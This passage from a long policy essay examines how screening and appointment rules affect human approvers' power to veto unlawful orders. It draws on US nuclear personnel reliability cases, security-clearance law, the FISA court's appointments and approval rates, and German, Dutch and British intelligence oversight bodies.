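Drug abuse was the most common cause, at 30% of removals over the whole period. Abrams credits most of the later decline to the drug testing that the military introduced in 1981. Between 1978 and 1989, about a fifth of removals were for "poor attitude or lack of motivation". That category could include both a bored mechanic and a launch officer with legal doubts, and the totals don't separate them.

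The programme has since shrunk, partly because the Air Force moved its guards to a separate one. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counted 10,603 certified people in the original programme at the end of 2016 and another 36,464 in the separate one.

### What unscreened approvers might do

The programme addresses real dangers. Abrams describes four cases connected with the submarine base at Bangor, Washington State, in the year from January 1989. A Marine guarding the weapons shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide. A technician whose job included helping to fire a submarine's missiles suffocated an elderly couple. A former commander at the base stabbed two people to death. Another missile technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself.

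All four men had passed the screening. The Navy later learned that people knew the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Bangor is therefore evidence for vetting, but also against trusting it too much. Abrams also notes that the rules at the time described the screening as a peacetime programme, so unscreened people might have ended up handling the weapons in a war.

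Stable people can be dangerous too. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that he had worked out how to launch well over a hundred missiles without authorisation. An approver might sell his consent to pay gambling debts, or give it to a blackmailer to protect a secret.

Vetting matters much more under alternative approval, where any one approver can authorize force, than under a joint rule. Under the missile crews' two-person rule, for example, an unstable approver can't start anything alone.

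### Two officers with doubts

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch missiles in 1973. He recalled on Radiolab (2017) that the job gave each officer more firepower than all the generals in history. After class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that some checks and balances prevented one man from launching on a whim.

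The Air Force took Hering off the course and eventually discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. According to Slate, Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed a way to recognise one. The Air Force said this information was beyond his "need to know". Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being".

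General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command when the discharge took effect, said that Hering had always attached conditions to turning his key, but Hering insisted that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience.

The Air Force had a serious case, because a launch officer with minutes to act cannot judge the president's sanity. If every officer set private conditions for launching, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched at all, which would weaken deterrence. Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* argues that the military as a whole provides the check, because the president can't launch anything by himself and the military will act only on a "properly evaluated, legal order". On this view, Hering's question was legitimate, but a launch officer was the wrong person to settle it.

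That answer requires senior officers who are willing to refuse. Hering was expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel when he asked his question. A service that discharges such officers mid-career will have fewer of them in its senior ranks.

Hering became a long-haul truck driver and later a counsellor. He told Slate he would ask the question again, but that he was perhaps "not a good match" for launch duty.

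Lieutenant John VanderMolen's case is better documented because he sued. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977), an instructor told missile trainees in 1970 to speak up immediately if they had qualms about nuclear weapons. VanderMolen had just learned that American strategy might involve destroying cities and that launch officers would not know their targets, and he spoke up. By his own account, he objected only to using nuclear weapons on civilians, but the board that removed him from the course recorded a broader objection, as had some of the officers who counselled him.

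A colonel assured VanderMolen that leaving would not harm his career, except by keeping him away from nuclear weapons. The screening manual at the time also said that disqualification was not in itself a reason for punishment. The Air Force nevertheless cancelled his promotion and discharged him in 1971 for expressing doubt that he could carry out a launch order. His immediate supervisor had called his work outstanding. Another officer gave him low marks while admitting he had never seen VanderMolen work.

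The court ordered the Air Force to reinstate him because the training board had denied him a lawyer, a transcript and other procedural rights. It did not decide whether officers are free to voice such doubts. Judge Roger Robb dissented, arguing that a soldier "whose obedience to legal orders is qualified or selective" does not belong in the military.

Robb's principle is reasonable for orders a soldier knows to be legal, but VanderMolen could not have known whether his orders would be legal, because nobody would tell him the targets. Removing everyone who has doubts in that position removes those who would refuse only unlawful orders along with those who would refuse lawful ones. His discharge also gave later trainees a good reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

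### What screening does to a veto

Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidates would refuse an unlawful order. A screen that removes 16 of them and nobody else leaves 4 refusers among 84 candidates, or just under 5%. If five people drawn from this pool must all approve an order, the chance that they block an unlawful one is 1 − (80/84)⁵, or 22%. Without the screen, it would be 67%. It would take 23 screened approvers to match the protection of five unscreened ones.

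A ruler could get this result without choosing the approvers. Even if an honest official drew all five by lot from the screened pool, they would block the order only 22% of the time.

Other kinds of vetting strengthen the veto. Suppose a ruler could easily bribe or blackmail 20 of the 80 candidates who would consent. Removing only those 20 leaves 20 refusers among 80 candidates, so the share of refusers rises from 20% to 25%.

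| Whom the screen removes | Share who would refuse | Five joint approvers block | Twenty joint approvers block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Four fifths of the refusers | 5% | 22% | 62% |
| The 20 who are easy to bribe or blackmail | 25% | 76% | More than 99% |

An outsider would struggle to distinguish these screens by their removal rates. The screen that ruins the veto rejects only 16 candidates in 100. The nuclear programme removed about the same share of its people every four years in the late 1970s, mostly for ordinary reasons such as drugs.

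The calculation assumes that the screen can identify refusers, which is hard. VanderMolen's screeners found him because he told them. A screen that relies on candid answers will miss people who hide their doubts. More refusers may therefore get through than the table implies, though they will have already chosen once to keep quiet.

### Clearances and the courts

Under the Defense Department's manual, anyone who loses a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, must also be removed from any nuclear post. Approvers over automated force would probably need clearances too, to see the intelligence behind a strike. Whoever controls clearances could then remove an approver who had years left in their term.

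GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017) notes that federal agencies apply common guidelines to security clearance decisions. The thirteen guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign ties, debt, drugs and the handling of secrets. An adjudicator in the agency, or in a central office for most Defense Department staff, weighs the evidence. Stars and Stripes' *DOD database found unreliable for tracking security clearance revocations* reports that the department revoked the eligibility of more than 16,000 military and civilian employees and another 2,500 contractors over five years.

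Under an executive order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, people who lose a clearance normally receive written reasons and a chance to reply. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field, though the head of the agency appoints the panel.

The courts offer limited help. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a refit facility for Trident submarines in Washington State until the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. The Court reasoned that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgement for the executive branch, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it. Lower courts have used the same reasoning to limit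 their own review, though some will hear a claim that a revocation violated the Constitution.

This deference makes sense when the evidence is secret and the person might be a spy. It also protects a president who revokes an approver's clearance because the approver refused an order, as long as he can claim a national security reason.

President Dwight Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 shows how broad a security test can become. It required federal employees to be reliable, trustworthy and of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". Its grounds for concern included sabotage, subversive associations and "sexual perversion". Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees, and agencies forced thousands of them out. The policy increased the risk of blackmail, because employees who would be ruined by exposure had more reason to give in to a blackmailer.

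A food and drug inspector was dismissed after being accused of associating with alleged communists. In his case, *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court limited such dismissals to jobs that affected national security. Clinton's 1995 order barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting clearances, and the nuclear manual now forbids it too.

The Soviet Union screened personnel for its nuclear forces by politics and ethnicity. According to Abrams, it chose recruits with "sound" political backgrounds for its missile forces. Russians were barely half the population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts.

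### Revocations and polygraphs since 2025

On returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind news stories about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Trump's order accused them of using their standing to manipulate an election. In March he withdrew access to classified information from fifteen people, including Biden and Kamala Harris, on the ground that it was no longer in the national interest for them to have it. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the revocation of 37 more clearances. She accused those people of abusing the public trust, for example by politicising or leaking intelligence.

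Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, was one of the fifteen. In 2019 he helped represent the official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid sued, arguing that the revocation was retaliation and that he had received none of the usual procedures. The government replied that *Egan* left such decisions to the president.

In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington granted Zaid a preliminary injunction. Ali reasoned that he could hear the constitutional claims without second-guessing any assessment of whether Zaid could keep secrets. The ruling still allowed agencies to revoke the clearance for independent reasons through the normal process. The government appealed. Earlier in 2025, four other judges in Washington had struck down orders against law firms that, among other things, directed agencies to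 suspend the clearances of the firms' lawyers.

These rulings suggest that *Egan* gives a revocation less protection when the president skips the usual process and makes his motive obvious. A more careful official could open an ordinary review, find an old debt or a foreign relative, and reach the same result with much less risk in court.

The disputes over polygraphs are similar. In March 2025 the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security said they would use the tests to find leakers, a recognised security purpose. But in July The New York Times reported that FBI examiners had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. The answer reveals little about whether someone can keep a secret.

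### Telling the two kinds of vetting apart

One way to tell vetting for reliability from a test of loyalty is to ask whether candidates must be loyal to the law or to a person. Eisenhower's order and the current nuclear manual both name the United States as the object of loyalty, so the examiners' questions are better evidence than the written standard. Questions about contact with foreign spies help protect the country, but examiners who ask about criticism of the director are protecting the director.

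It also matters whether a past refusal counts against a candidate. Refusing a lawful order is a fair reason for rejection, but refusing an unlawful one should count in the candidate's favour, and asking how to tell the two apart should at least not count against them. The nuclear manual doesn't list such questions as a fault, but "loss of confidence" is broad enough to cover them.

Who decides, and who hears appeals, may matter most, because a ruler who controls both can ignore good criteria.

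| | Loyalty owed to | Effect of a past refusal | Who decides | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reliability programme | The United States | Can count as a poor attitude or loss of confidence | The commander | A more senior official |
| Clearances under the 1995 order | The United States | Not listed as a ground | The agency | A panel that the agency head appoints |
| Trump's memorandum of March 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | The president | Nobody in the executive branch |
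| Vetting that would protect a veto | The law | Counts against a candidate only if the order was lawful | A body the ruler doesn't control | A court or another independent body |

If these decisions moved outside the government, an independent body would need access to secret evidence, and it might act too slowly against an approver who really was working for a foreign power. One compromise would let a commander suspend an approver immediately but require the independent body to confirm the suspension within days. Until it did, the suspended approver's post would have to count as a refusal to authorize force. Otherwise, a ruler could bypass approvers by suspending them just before an operation.

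A vetting body could test its screen by running an exercise beforehand in which every candidate receives a mix of lawful and unlawful orders. It would withhold the results from the screeners, then compare the candidates who passed the screening with those who failed. Candidates might behave better in an exercise than in a real crisis, but that would affect both groups. If those who passed had refused fewer of the unlawful orders than those who failed, the screen would be removing the people most needed as approvers.

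## What happens when one person appoints every approver?

The Chief Justice alone picks all eleven judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance for American intelligence agencies. The president, whose agencies request the surveillance, has no say in the choice. The court's record of nearly fifty years is therefore evidence of what happens when one person other than the ruler appoints every approver.

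These judges approve wiretaps and searches, not force. A judge can stop a wiretap and order the recordings destroyed, but nobody can undo a killing. The government also normally submits a draft request at least seven days before it wants a ruling, while a drone operator may have seconds. The staffing problem is more similar, because a few people hold a veto, judge secret evidence from one side, and keep getting new requests from that side.

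### Eleven judges, one at a time

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after agencies had collected information on many Americans with little oversight. A judge must decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is likely to use the phone line or other facility the government wants to tap (Donohue, 2021).

The statute, which PolicyRisk's *Designation of judges* summarises, requires the Chief Justice to choose the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's judges from sitting federal district judges in at least seven of the country's judicial circuits. At least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. The Senate confirmed each of them as a district judge, but nobody confirms them for this post. Each serves a single seven-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign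 Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, and the terms end in different years. The judges continue to sit as district judges with life tenure, so a president can't dismiss them or cut their pay, though he can still promote a cooperative one to an appeals court.

One of the eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week. According to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, the court's staff lawyers analyse the government's draft request in writing, the duty judge forms a preliminary view, and a staff lawyer relays it to the government. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, drop it or file a final version. Only government lawyers may file. The target is not told, because a warning would defeat the purpose, so the judge normally hears only the government's side.

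The government needs only one of the court's eleven judges to approve an application. If it could take a refused application to the other judges in turn, blocking it would require all eleven to refuse. The statute prevents this by barring any other single judge on the court from hearing an application that one judge has denied, and it requires the first judge to give written reasons. But the bar applies only to denials, and most unfavorable reactions come earlier, while the application is still a draft.

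### Whom the Chief Justices chose

*The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* (2014), a note in a Harvard law journal, reports that Representative Allen Ertel objected to the design when Congress adopted it in 1978. He warned that a Chief Justice "can appoint people who have his predisposition" and could keep doing so for life.

Ruger (2004), in *The Judicial Appointment Power of the Chief Justice*, explains why the Chief Justice's power to appoint judges to special courts is unusual. The Chief Justice needs nobody's agreement, whereas a president needs the Senate's to appoint a judge. He also knows what kind of question the chosen judges will decide, while most federal courts hear many kinds of case. He can therefore influence results without discussing a case with the judges. After reviewing the special-court appointments of Warren Burger and William Rehnquist, Ruger concluded that Chief Justices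 had at least occasionally used them to advance their own preferences.

In *Chief Justice Rehnquist's Appointments to the FISA Court* (2007), Ruger called the government's success rate in that court "unparalleled in any other American court". Palmer cites the study in *Does the Chief Justice Make Partisan Appointments to Special Courts and Panels?* (2016) for the worry that panels of Republican appointees may defer more to the government on security and care less about privacy.

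Palmer tested whether chance could explain the party balance by simulating a neutral Chief Justice's choices over 36 years. He found less than a 1% chance of picking as many Republican appointees as the actual Chief Justices had. The judges' age, experience, gender and caseload did not explain the choices either. This is good evidence of a partisan tilt, but a Chief Justice who simply prefers judges he knows and trusts could produce the same tilt without planning it.

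In July 2013 The New York Times found that 86% of Chief Justice John Roberts's choices for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court were Republican appointees and 50% had worked in the executive branch, according to Sullum. The figures for his two predecessors were 66% and 39%. By May 2015 the Republican share of Roberts's choices had fallen to 71% of 17, according to Brookings' *Changing composition of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2015). Both percentages would be correct if 12 of his first 14 choices were Republican appointees and none of the next three were. Those three came after Edward Snowden's leaks had drawn public attention to the court. The timing suggests that the attention may have changed how Roberts chose judges, but three appointments are too few to show that it did.

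Former prosecutors made up 73% of Burger's choices and 59% of Roberts's. None of the eleven judges due to sit from May 2015 had been a public defender, and only five of the 47 who served before them had. Brookings warns that it is hard to link any of these backgrounds to the judges' rulings, most of which are secret.

### Two counts of the same decisions

Clarke reports that federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table from a privacy group, lists no rejections before 2003 and four that year. Two of those cases later ended in approvals, according to an older edition, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*. A judge approved amended orders in one later the same day, and the court approved a revised application in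 the other the next year.

These figures covered only final applications. Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the courts' administrators have published their own count, which includes drafts the government abandoned after learning that the judge would not approve them, and changes judges made to draft orders.

How often the judges appear to object depends heavily on which applications are counted. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the judges approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight. The same letter gives the courts' count of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright.

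The table below uses the courts' count of these applications, taken from EPIC up to 2023, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts for 2024 and the Department of Justice for 2025. Some rows are off by one, as happens when an application carries over into the next year.

| Year | Proposed | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied wholly or partly | Share modified or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
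| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 358 | 249 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 363 | 270 | 78 | 14 | 25% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

The new counting method has also misled people. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected more applications in 2017 than in its whole earlier history, but this compared the fuller count for 2017 with a narrower count for nearly all the earlier years. By the fuller count, the judges had already rejected 34 applications in whole or in part in 2016.

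A modification is also much less than a refusal. The judge may change the target, shorten the surveillance, or just add a reporting requirement, and the government still gets its order. But the count leaves out cases in which a judge's questions led the government to add evidence without changing the order. In 2013 remarks quoted in Techdirt's *How Three Decades Of Conservative Chief Justices Turned The FISA Court* (2013), Ruger said that modifications suggest the judges take "a real look" at requests. He did not think modifications settled whether the court was a balanced check on the government.

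### Why a strict court and a captured one can look alike

Clarke argues that the 99.97% approval rate proves very little, though critics have often treated it as proof that the judges approve anything. Government lawyers deal with the same court constantly, know what its judges will accept, and have little reason to spend weeks on a request that will fail.

Suppose the government wants to make 1,000 requests, of which 200 are unlawful. If the judges always refuse unlawful requests, the government learns to file only the other 800, and the judges approve 100% of them. If the judges approve anything, the government files all 1,000, and the approval rate is still 100%, but it now includes the 200 unlawful requests.

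The approval rate for ordinary criminal wiretaps supports Clarke's argument. State and federal agencies requested 50,419 of them between 1968 and 2012, and judges approved 99.93%. The Chief Justice doesn't pick those judges, so his choices can't explain that rate. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that the surveillance court's approval rate was near 100% both before and after Roberts began choosing its members. Ordinary judges may rubber-stamp wiretaps too, though a defendant can usually challenge an ordinary wiretap at trial, which gives the police a reason to be careful that intelligence officers mostly lack.

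Other records might reveal a captured court if approval rates can't. Changes to drafts explain part of the old near-perfect approval record. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, counted substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months of 2013, while the official figures for that year show modifications in about 2% of applications. Neither count includes requests that agency lawyers never drafted. An inspector with access to the agencies' files could count those requests and check whether the lawyers gave up on them because of the court.

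James Carr, a former judge of the court, has argued that the approvals result from the law's low standard of probable cause rather than from judges' deference. Independent lawyers with clearances could test this by reading a random sample of approved applications. They would check whether nearly all met the standard, as Carr's explanation implies, or whether many fell short, which would mean the judges were too permissive.

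To measure the effect of one-sided hearings, researchers would need to compare similar requests heard with and without an opponent. Cases in other courts offer a rough substitute. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006, but in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York heard both sides and ruled that the statute did not allow it. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the surveillance court has repeatedly approved the rules for searching this data. Common Dreams reports that a federal judge in New York found warrantless searches of this data unconstitutional after more than a decade of litigation in one man's case. But people tend to litigate the most doubtful programmes, so neither case shows that routine wiretaps would fail if someone opposed them.

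Comparing judges across the weekly rota could reveal the effect of choosing particular judges. If applications arrive regardless of who is on duty, each judge receives a similar mix, so lasting differences in how often they object must come from the judges. If the government instead saves weak requests for friendly judges, those requests would cluster in the weeks when those judges are on duty. The official reports do not break results down by judge. Even if they did, the comparison would miss the effect of a Chief Justice picking deferential judges from both parties, unless judges he had not picked read the same applications.

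### Documented refusals

A court's refusal of a government request does not always show that the court is independent. According to the Federal Judicial Center (2023), in June 1981 the attorney general applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to conduct a physical search, but asked the court to deny the application, arguing that it had no jurisdiction over such searches. The presiding judge agreed. The ruling was the court's first public opinion, and it left these searches outside the court's control until Congress changed the law in 1994.

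The court also refused the government in May 2002, when it rejected and rewrote the Justice Department's procedures for sharing intelligence. The government appealed to a three-judge court of review, which had never met before, and won in November. Ruger notes that Ronald Reagan had appointed all three judges to the bench and that Rehnquist had chosen them for the review court. Rehnquist had therefore chosen the judges of both courts, and only the government could appeal.

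The Federation of American Scientists has collected later orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In March 2009, after the National Security Agency reported breaking the rules for searching phone records, the court required the agency to seek approval case by case and did not lift the restriction until September. In October 2011, Judge John Bates ruled that part of the agency's internet collection violated both the statute and the Constitution. He approved revised rules the next month.

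The Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four different judges had approved them, all relying on the FBI for their facts. In December 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate.

These judges clearly acted independently, but they usually made the government change its methods and then let it continue. In 2009 and 2019, they discovered the problem only after approving the surveillance. Finding such errors afterwards would be much less useful if they had approved a strike.

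### Advisers, circuit judges and the Senate

The 2015 law gave the court outside advisers, called *amici curiae*. A judge must appoint one when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. In April 2024 Congress extended the rule to the yearly review of certifications, which set the categories and rules for Section 702 collection, and added a second exception for undue delay. In 2024, a year with 352 other applications, the Administrative Office counted seven appointments of five people and no use of the exceptions.

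An adviser can make the opposing argument that a one-sided hearing lacks. But the presiding judges choose the pool of advisers, and the judge hearing the case decides whether the question is significant enough to need an adviser. Most applications depend on facts about a particular target, and a legal adviser who never sees those applications can't spot a false statement in them.

Other proposals would change who picks the judges. The Congressional Research Service has examined bills that would give the choice to officials in all three branches. A 2013 Senate bill would have had each circuit's chief judge propose a judge, subject to the Chief Justice's approval. Circuit chief judges get the post mainly by seniority, so no president can quickly replace them with allies. Ruger suggested giving the choice to the Judicial Conference, a body of senior judges.

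Dividing the appointments among several people makes little difference as long as one judge decides each request. Suppose each appointer has a 50% chance of choosing only judges who never refuse, and judges chosen by the other appointers refuse an unlawful request 20% of the time.

| Who must approve | One appointer | A different appointer for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge on duty | 10% chance of a block | 10% chance of a block |
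| Three judges together | 24% | 27% |
| All eleven together | 46% | 69% |

If the government could wait for a week when a friendly judge is on duty, dividing the appointments among several people might weaken the veto. Eleven separate appointers would almost certainly produce at least one judge who never refuses, and the government would need only that judge's approval. Having several appointers strengthens the veto only if several judges must agree.

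A 2013 House bill would have required the Senate to confirm the judges, but it also had the president nominate them, which would let the side that wants surveillance help choose who approves it. Congress could instead have the Senate confirm the Chief Justice's choices. That would add a check without involving the president, although his party often controls the Senate, and long confirmation fights could leave seats empty. Brookings argues that Congress should first be convinced that the present method is seriously flawed and cannot correct itself. Roberts's later choices somewhat support that caution.

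### What the 2026 fight over Section 702 changed

Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026. A bipartisan group of lawmakers blocked a long extension and demanded, at a minimum, that the FBI get a warrant before looking at Americans' communications (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). Congress passed short extensions instead. Another attempt failed in June with opposition from both parties, and the authority was due to lapse on 12 June (Tucker, 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*).

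The dispute was mainly about which searches need a judge's consent, and it left the Chief Justice's power to choose the judges unchanged. At present the court's judges review the programme's rules once a year, and a single approval covers a vast number of searches. A warrant rule would give judges many more chances to refuse, though each decision would still rest on the government's account of the facts.

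Lawmakers did debate the staffing of the side that seeks approval. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice as acting director of national intelligence, could sink the extension. The director helps write the certifications that the court reviews. Some lawmakers evidently thought the court was not enough protection against a director they distrusted.

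### How far an outside appointer helps

Having someone outside the executive choose the approvers protects best against a president who wants to act quickly. He can't pick a judge for one operation, dismiss a judge who refuses, or promise a judge another term. To pack the court lawfully under the present rules, he would have to wait for a vacancy for Chief Justice and get an ally confirmed by the Senate. With eleven seats and seven-year terms, the new Chief Justice would then take about four years to choose a majority. But the president might need only one loyal judge if he could time his requests to reach that judge.

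The design gives much less protection against the Chief Justice. Staggered terms stop a president from filling every seat at once, but a Chief Justice who serves longer than seven years eventually picks every judge. Three Chief Justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, have chosen the judges since 1978. Each could choose judges who saw security much as he did without orders from a president. A Chief Justice who sincerely believes that the executive deserves deference could weaken the veto as much as a corrupt one.

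Having someone outside the executive appoint the approvers also does not force the executive to seek their approval. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency ran a secret wiretapping programme without the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the government did not bring the programme under the court's supervision until January 2007.

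## Do opposition nominees and supermajority votes keep a body independent?

The Chief Justice chooses every judge on the US surveillance court. Parliaments that don't want one person to choose every approver often give the opposition a say in appointments. Some let opposition parties fill certain seats alone. Others let those parties nominate candidates whom the majority must then elect, or require a supermajority, such as two thirds, to fill any seat. All of these rules can produce a multiparty body, but they give a minority very different powers.

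A party that fills its own seat can choose someone the government dislikes, but a party that can only nominate has to offer someone the majority will accept, and the majority can always leave the seat empty. Under a two-thirds rule, a minority with more than a third of the votes can block any candidate but can't install one of its own.

### What one opposition seat is worth

Suppose five approvers control an automated force and the governing party has filled four of the seats with loyalists. The opposition's own choice for the fifth seat would refuse 60% of unlawful orders. If the opposition's nominee needs the governing party's votes, that party can reject candidates until the opposition offers a milder one, who would refuse 20%. Suppose instead that all five seats need a supermajority, and the parties settle on five people who would each independently refuse 20%.

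| How the seats are filled | All five must consent | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition fills one seat itself | 60% chance of a block | 0% |
| Opposition nominates for one seat, majority elects | 20% | 0% |
| Every seat needs a supermajority | 67% | 6% |
| Governing party fills every seat | 0% | 0% |

Under joint approval, one member chosen by the opposition itself can veto any decision, which is nearly as effective here as filling all five seats by consensus. Under majority vote, the same member is outvoted four to one every time. They can still read the file, argue with the others and perhaps warn people in parliament, but they can't block a decision.

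A single opposition member with a veto might try to embarrass the government by refusing lawful orders, and nobody could outvote the refusal. Requiring written legal reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

Parties fill the seats on the Dutch lower house's intelligence committee (CIVD) themselves. Its members are leaders of party groups, so a party chooses its committee member by choosing its leader. According to the committee, the leaders of five groups sat on it from 12 November 2025, including Geert Wilders of the PVV and Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks-PvdA. But the committee only oversees the intelligence services and cannot veto their operations.

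### Germany's empty seats

Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel oversees the federal intelligence services. Every party in the Bundestag, the lower house, may nominate members, but a nominee needs the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members (316 of 630).

In June 2025 the parties nominated nine people to the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, listed in the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025). Three came from the conservative CDU/CSU and two from the Social Democrats (SPD), who govern together, two from the far-right AfD, and one each from the Greens and the Left. The Bundestag elected six, Das Parlament reports, and rejected Martin Hess and Gerold Otten of the AfD and Heidi Reichinnek of the Left. The AfD nominated Hess and Otten again in a Bundestag paper of 5 May 2026, so the party's seats were still empty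 almost a year later.

The governing parties hold 328 seats, according to *Results of the 2025 German federal election*, so they can accept or reject any nominee if their members vote together. They ended up with five of the six filled seats on the panel instead of five of nine. The panel needs the votes of two thirds of the members present to publish an assessment of a particular case, so the governing parties need no opposition votes when six members are present, whereas they would have needed at least one with nine.

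The majority had a serious reason to keep the AfD out. The domestic intelligence service had classed the party as extremist in May 2025, a decision the party challenged in court, and a panel member from the AfD would have overseen the service that was watching it. But the rule doesn't require the majority to have a good reason or to give one, so the majority could just as easily block a nominee for asking too many questions.

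Parliamentary custom didn't protect the opposition either. As the largest opposition party, the AfD expected to chair the budget committee, but in May 2025 the committees rejected all its candidates for chair. The Constitutional Court had ruled that the party was entitled to equal treatment but that committee members could choose their own chairs, according to Duitsland Instituut's *Bondsdagleden wijzen alle AfD-commissievoorzitters af* (2025).

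The panel elects the members of the Independent Control Council, which approves surveillance. The council reviews whether technical surveillance by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, is lawful. According to the government's draft law (Bundesregierung, 2020), the Constitutional Court had demanded a court-like check with the power to make final decisions. The court also required that the overseers have their own budget, control their own staff and set their own procedure (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020).

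The council's six judicial members come from the senior federal courts and serve for twelve years. These conditions stop a coalition from appointing party officials. But a party without a seat on the panel has no vote on which judges join the council, which holds the veto.

The council's powers are also narrow. *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, a paper from the Berlin think tank interface, points out that the council covers only the BND's technical surveillance. The BND has even used the council to resist other overseers. When the federal data protection commissioner asked to see certain hacking orders, the BND replied that only the council could review their lawfulness, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2026), the top administrative court. In March 2026 that court ruled that the commissioner could not sue for access.

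### Leaving the choice to judges and ministers

The Dutch and British review bodies keep party politicians off the board. In both countries a minister must first authorise an intrusive measure and the reviewers must then approve it, so both are part of the approval loop.

The Dutch board, TIB, has two members with long experience as judges and one technical expert. The lower house nominates them from a list that the heads of other independent institutions draw up, and the government appoints them. In 2025 the board decided 4,615 requests and refused 206, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% in 2024. The services revised most of the refused requests, for example by aiming them at fewer people, and the board then approved them. Sixty requests, or 1.3% of the total, stayed refused.

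Some of these refusals reflect poor paperwork more than a strict board. TIB judged that the civilian service could have avoided just over a quarter of its refusals, and the military service about 15%, by including all the required information. It partly blamed the civilian service's decision to do less internal legal checking. TIB refused other requests on principle, such as plans to spy on people who posed no threat but might have information about someone who did.

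Since July 2024, a minister has been able to appeal some of the board's refusals to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. In the first such appeal, in 2025, the court annulled the refusal because it rested on facts that turned out to be wrong. Appeals protect the government from mistaken vetoes, but the board says that writing refusals that can withstand them takes up much of its small staff's time.

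The board (TIB) has also helped a service keep an operation going. It expected to have to refuse an extension under a new temporary law, so it suggested that the service apply under the older law, and then approved that request. It explains that an interruption could have harmed national security. Its suggestion may have been sensible, but it shows that reviewers with no party ties can still come to share the requester's concerns.

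In Britain, the prime minister appoints the Judicial Commissioners from serving or former senior judges, on the recommendation of the heads of the judiciary and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. The opposition has no part in this. The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from their own office, IPCO. They refused about 0.2% of the roughly 7,200 applications in the categories for which the report lists refusals, including eight of 3,036 warrants to hack particular targets and one of 3,059 to intercept communications. They asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applications later succeeded.

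The commissioners depend on the government for money. The Home Secretary, who authorises many of the warrants they review, allocated their office about 4% less for 2025/26 than for the year before. The office had already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work.

### Why the refusal rates don't rank the bodies

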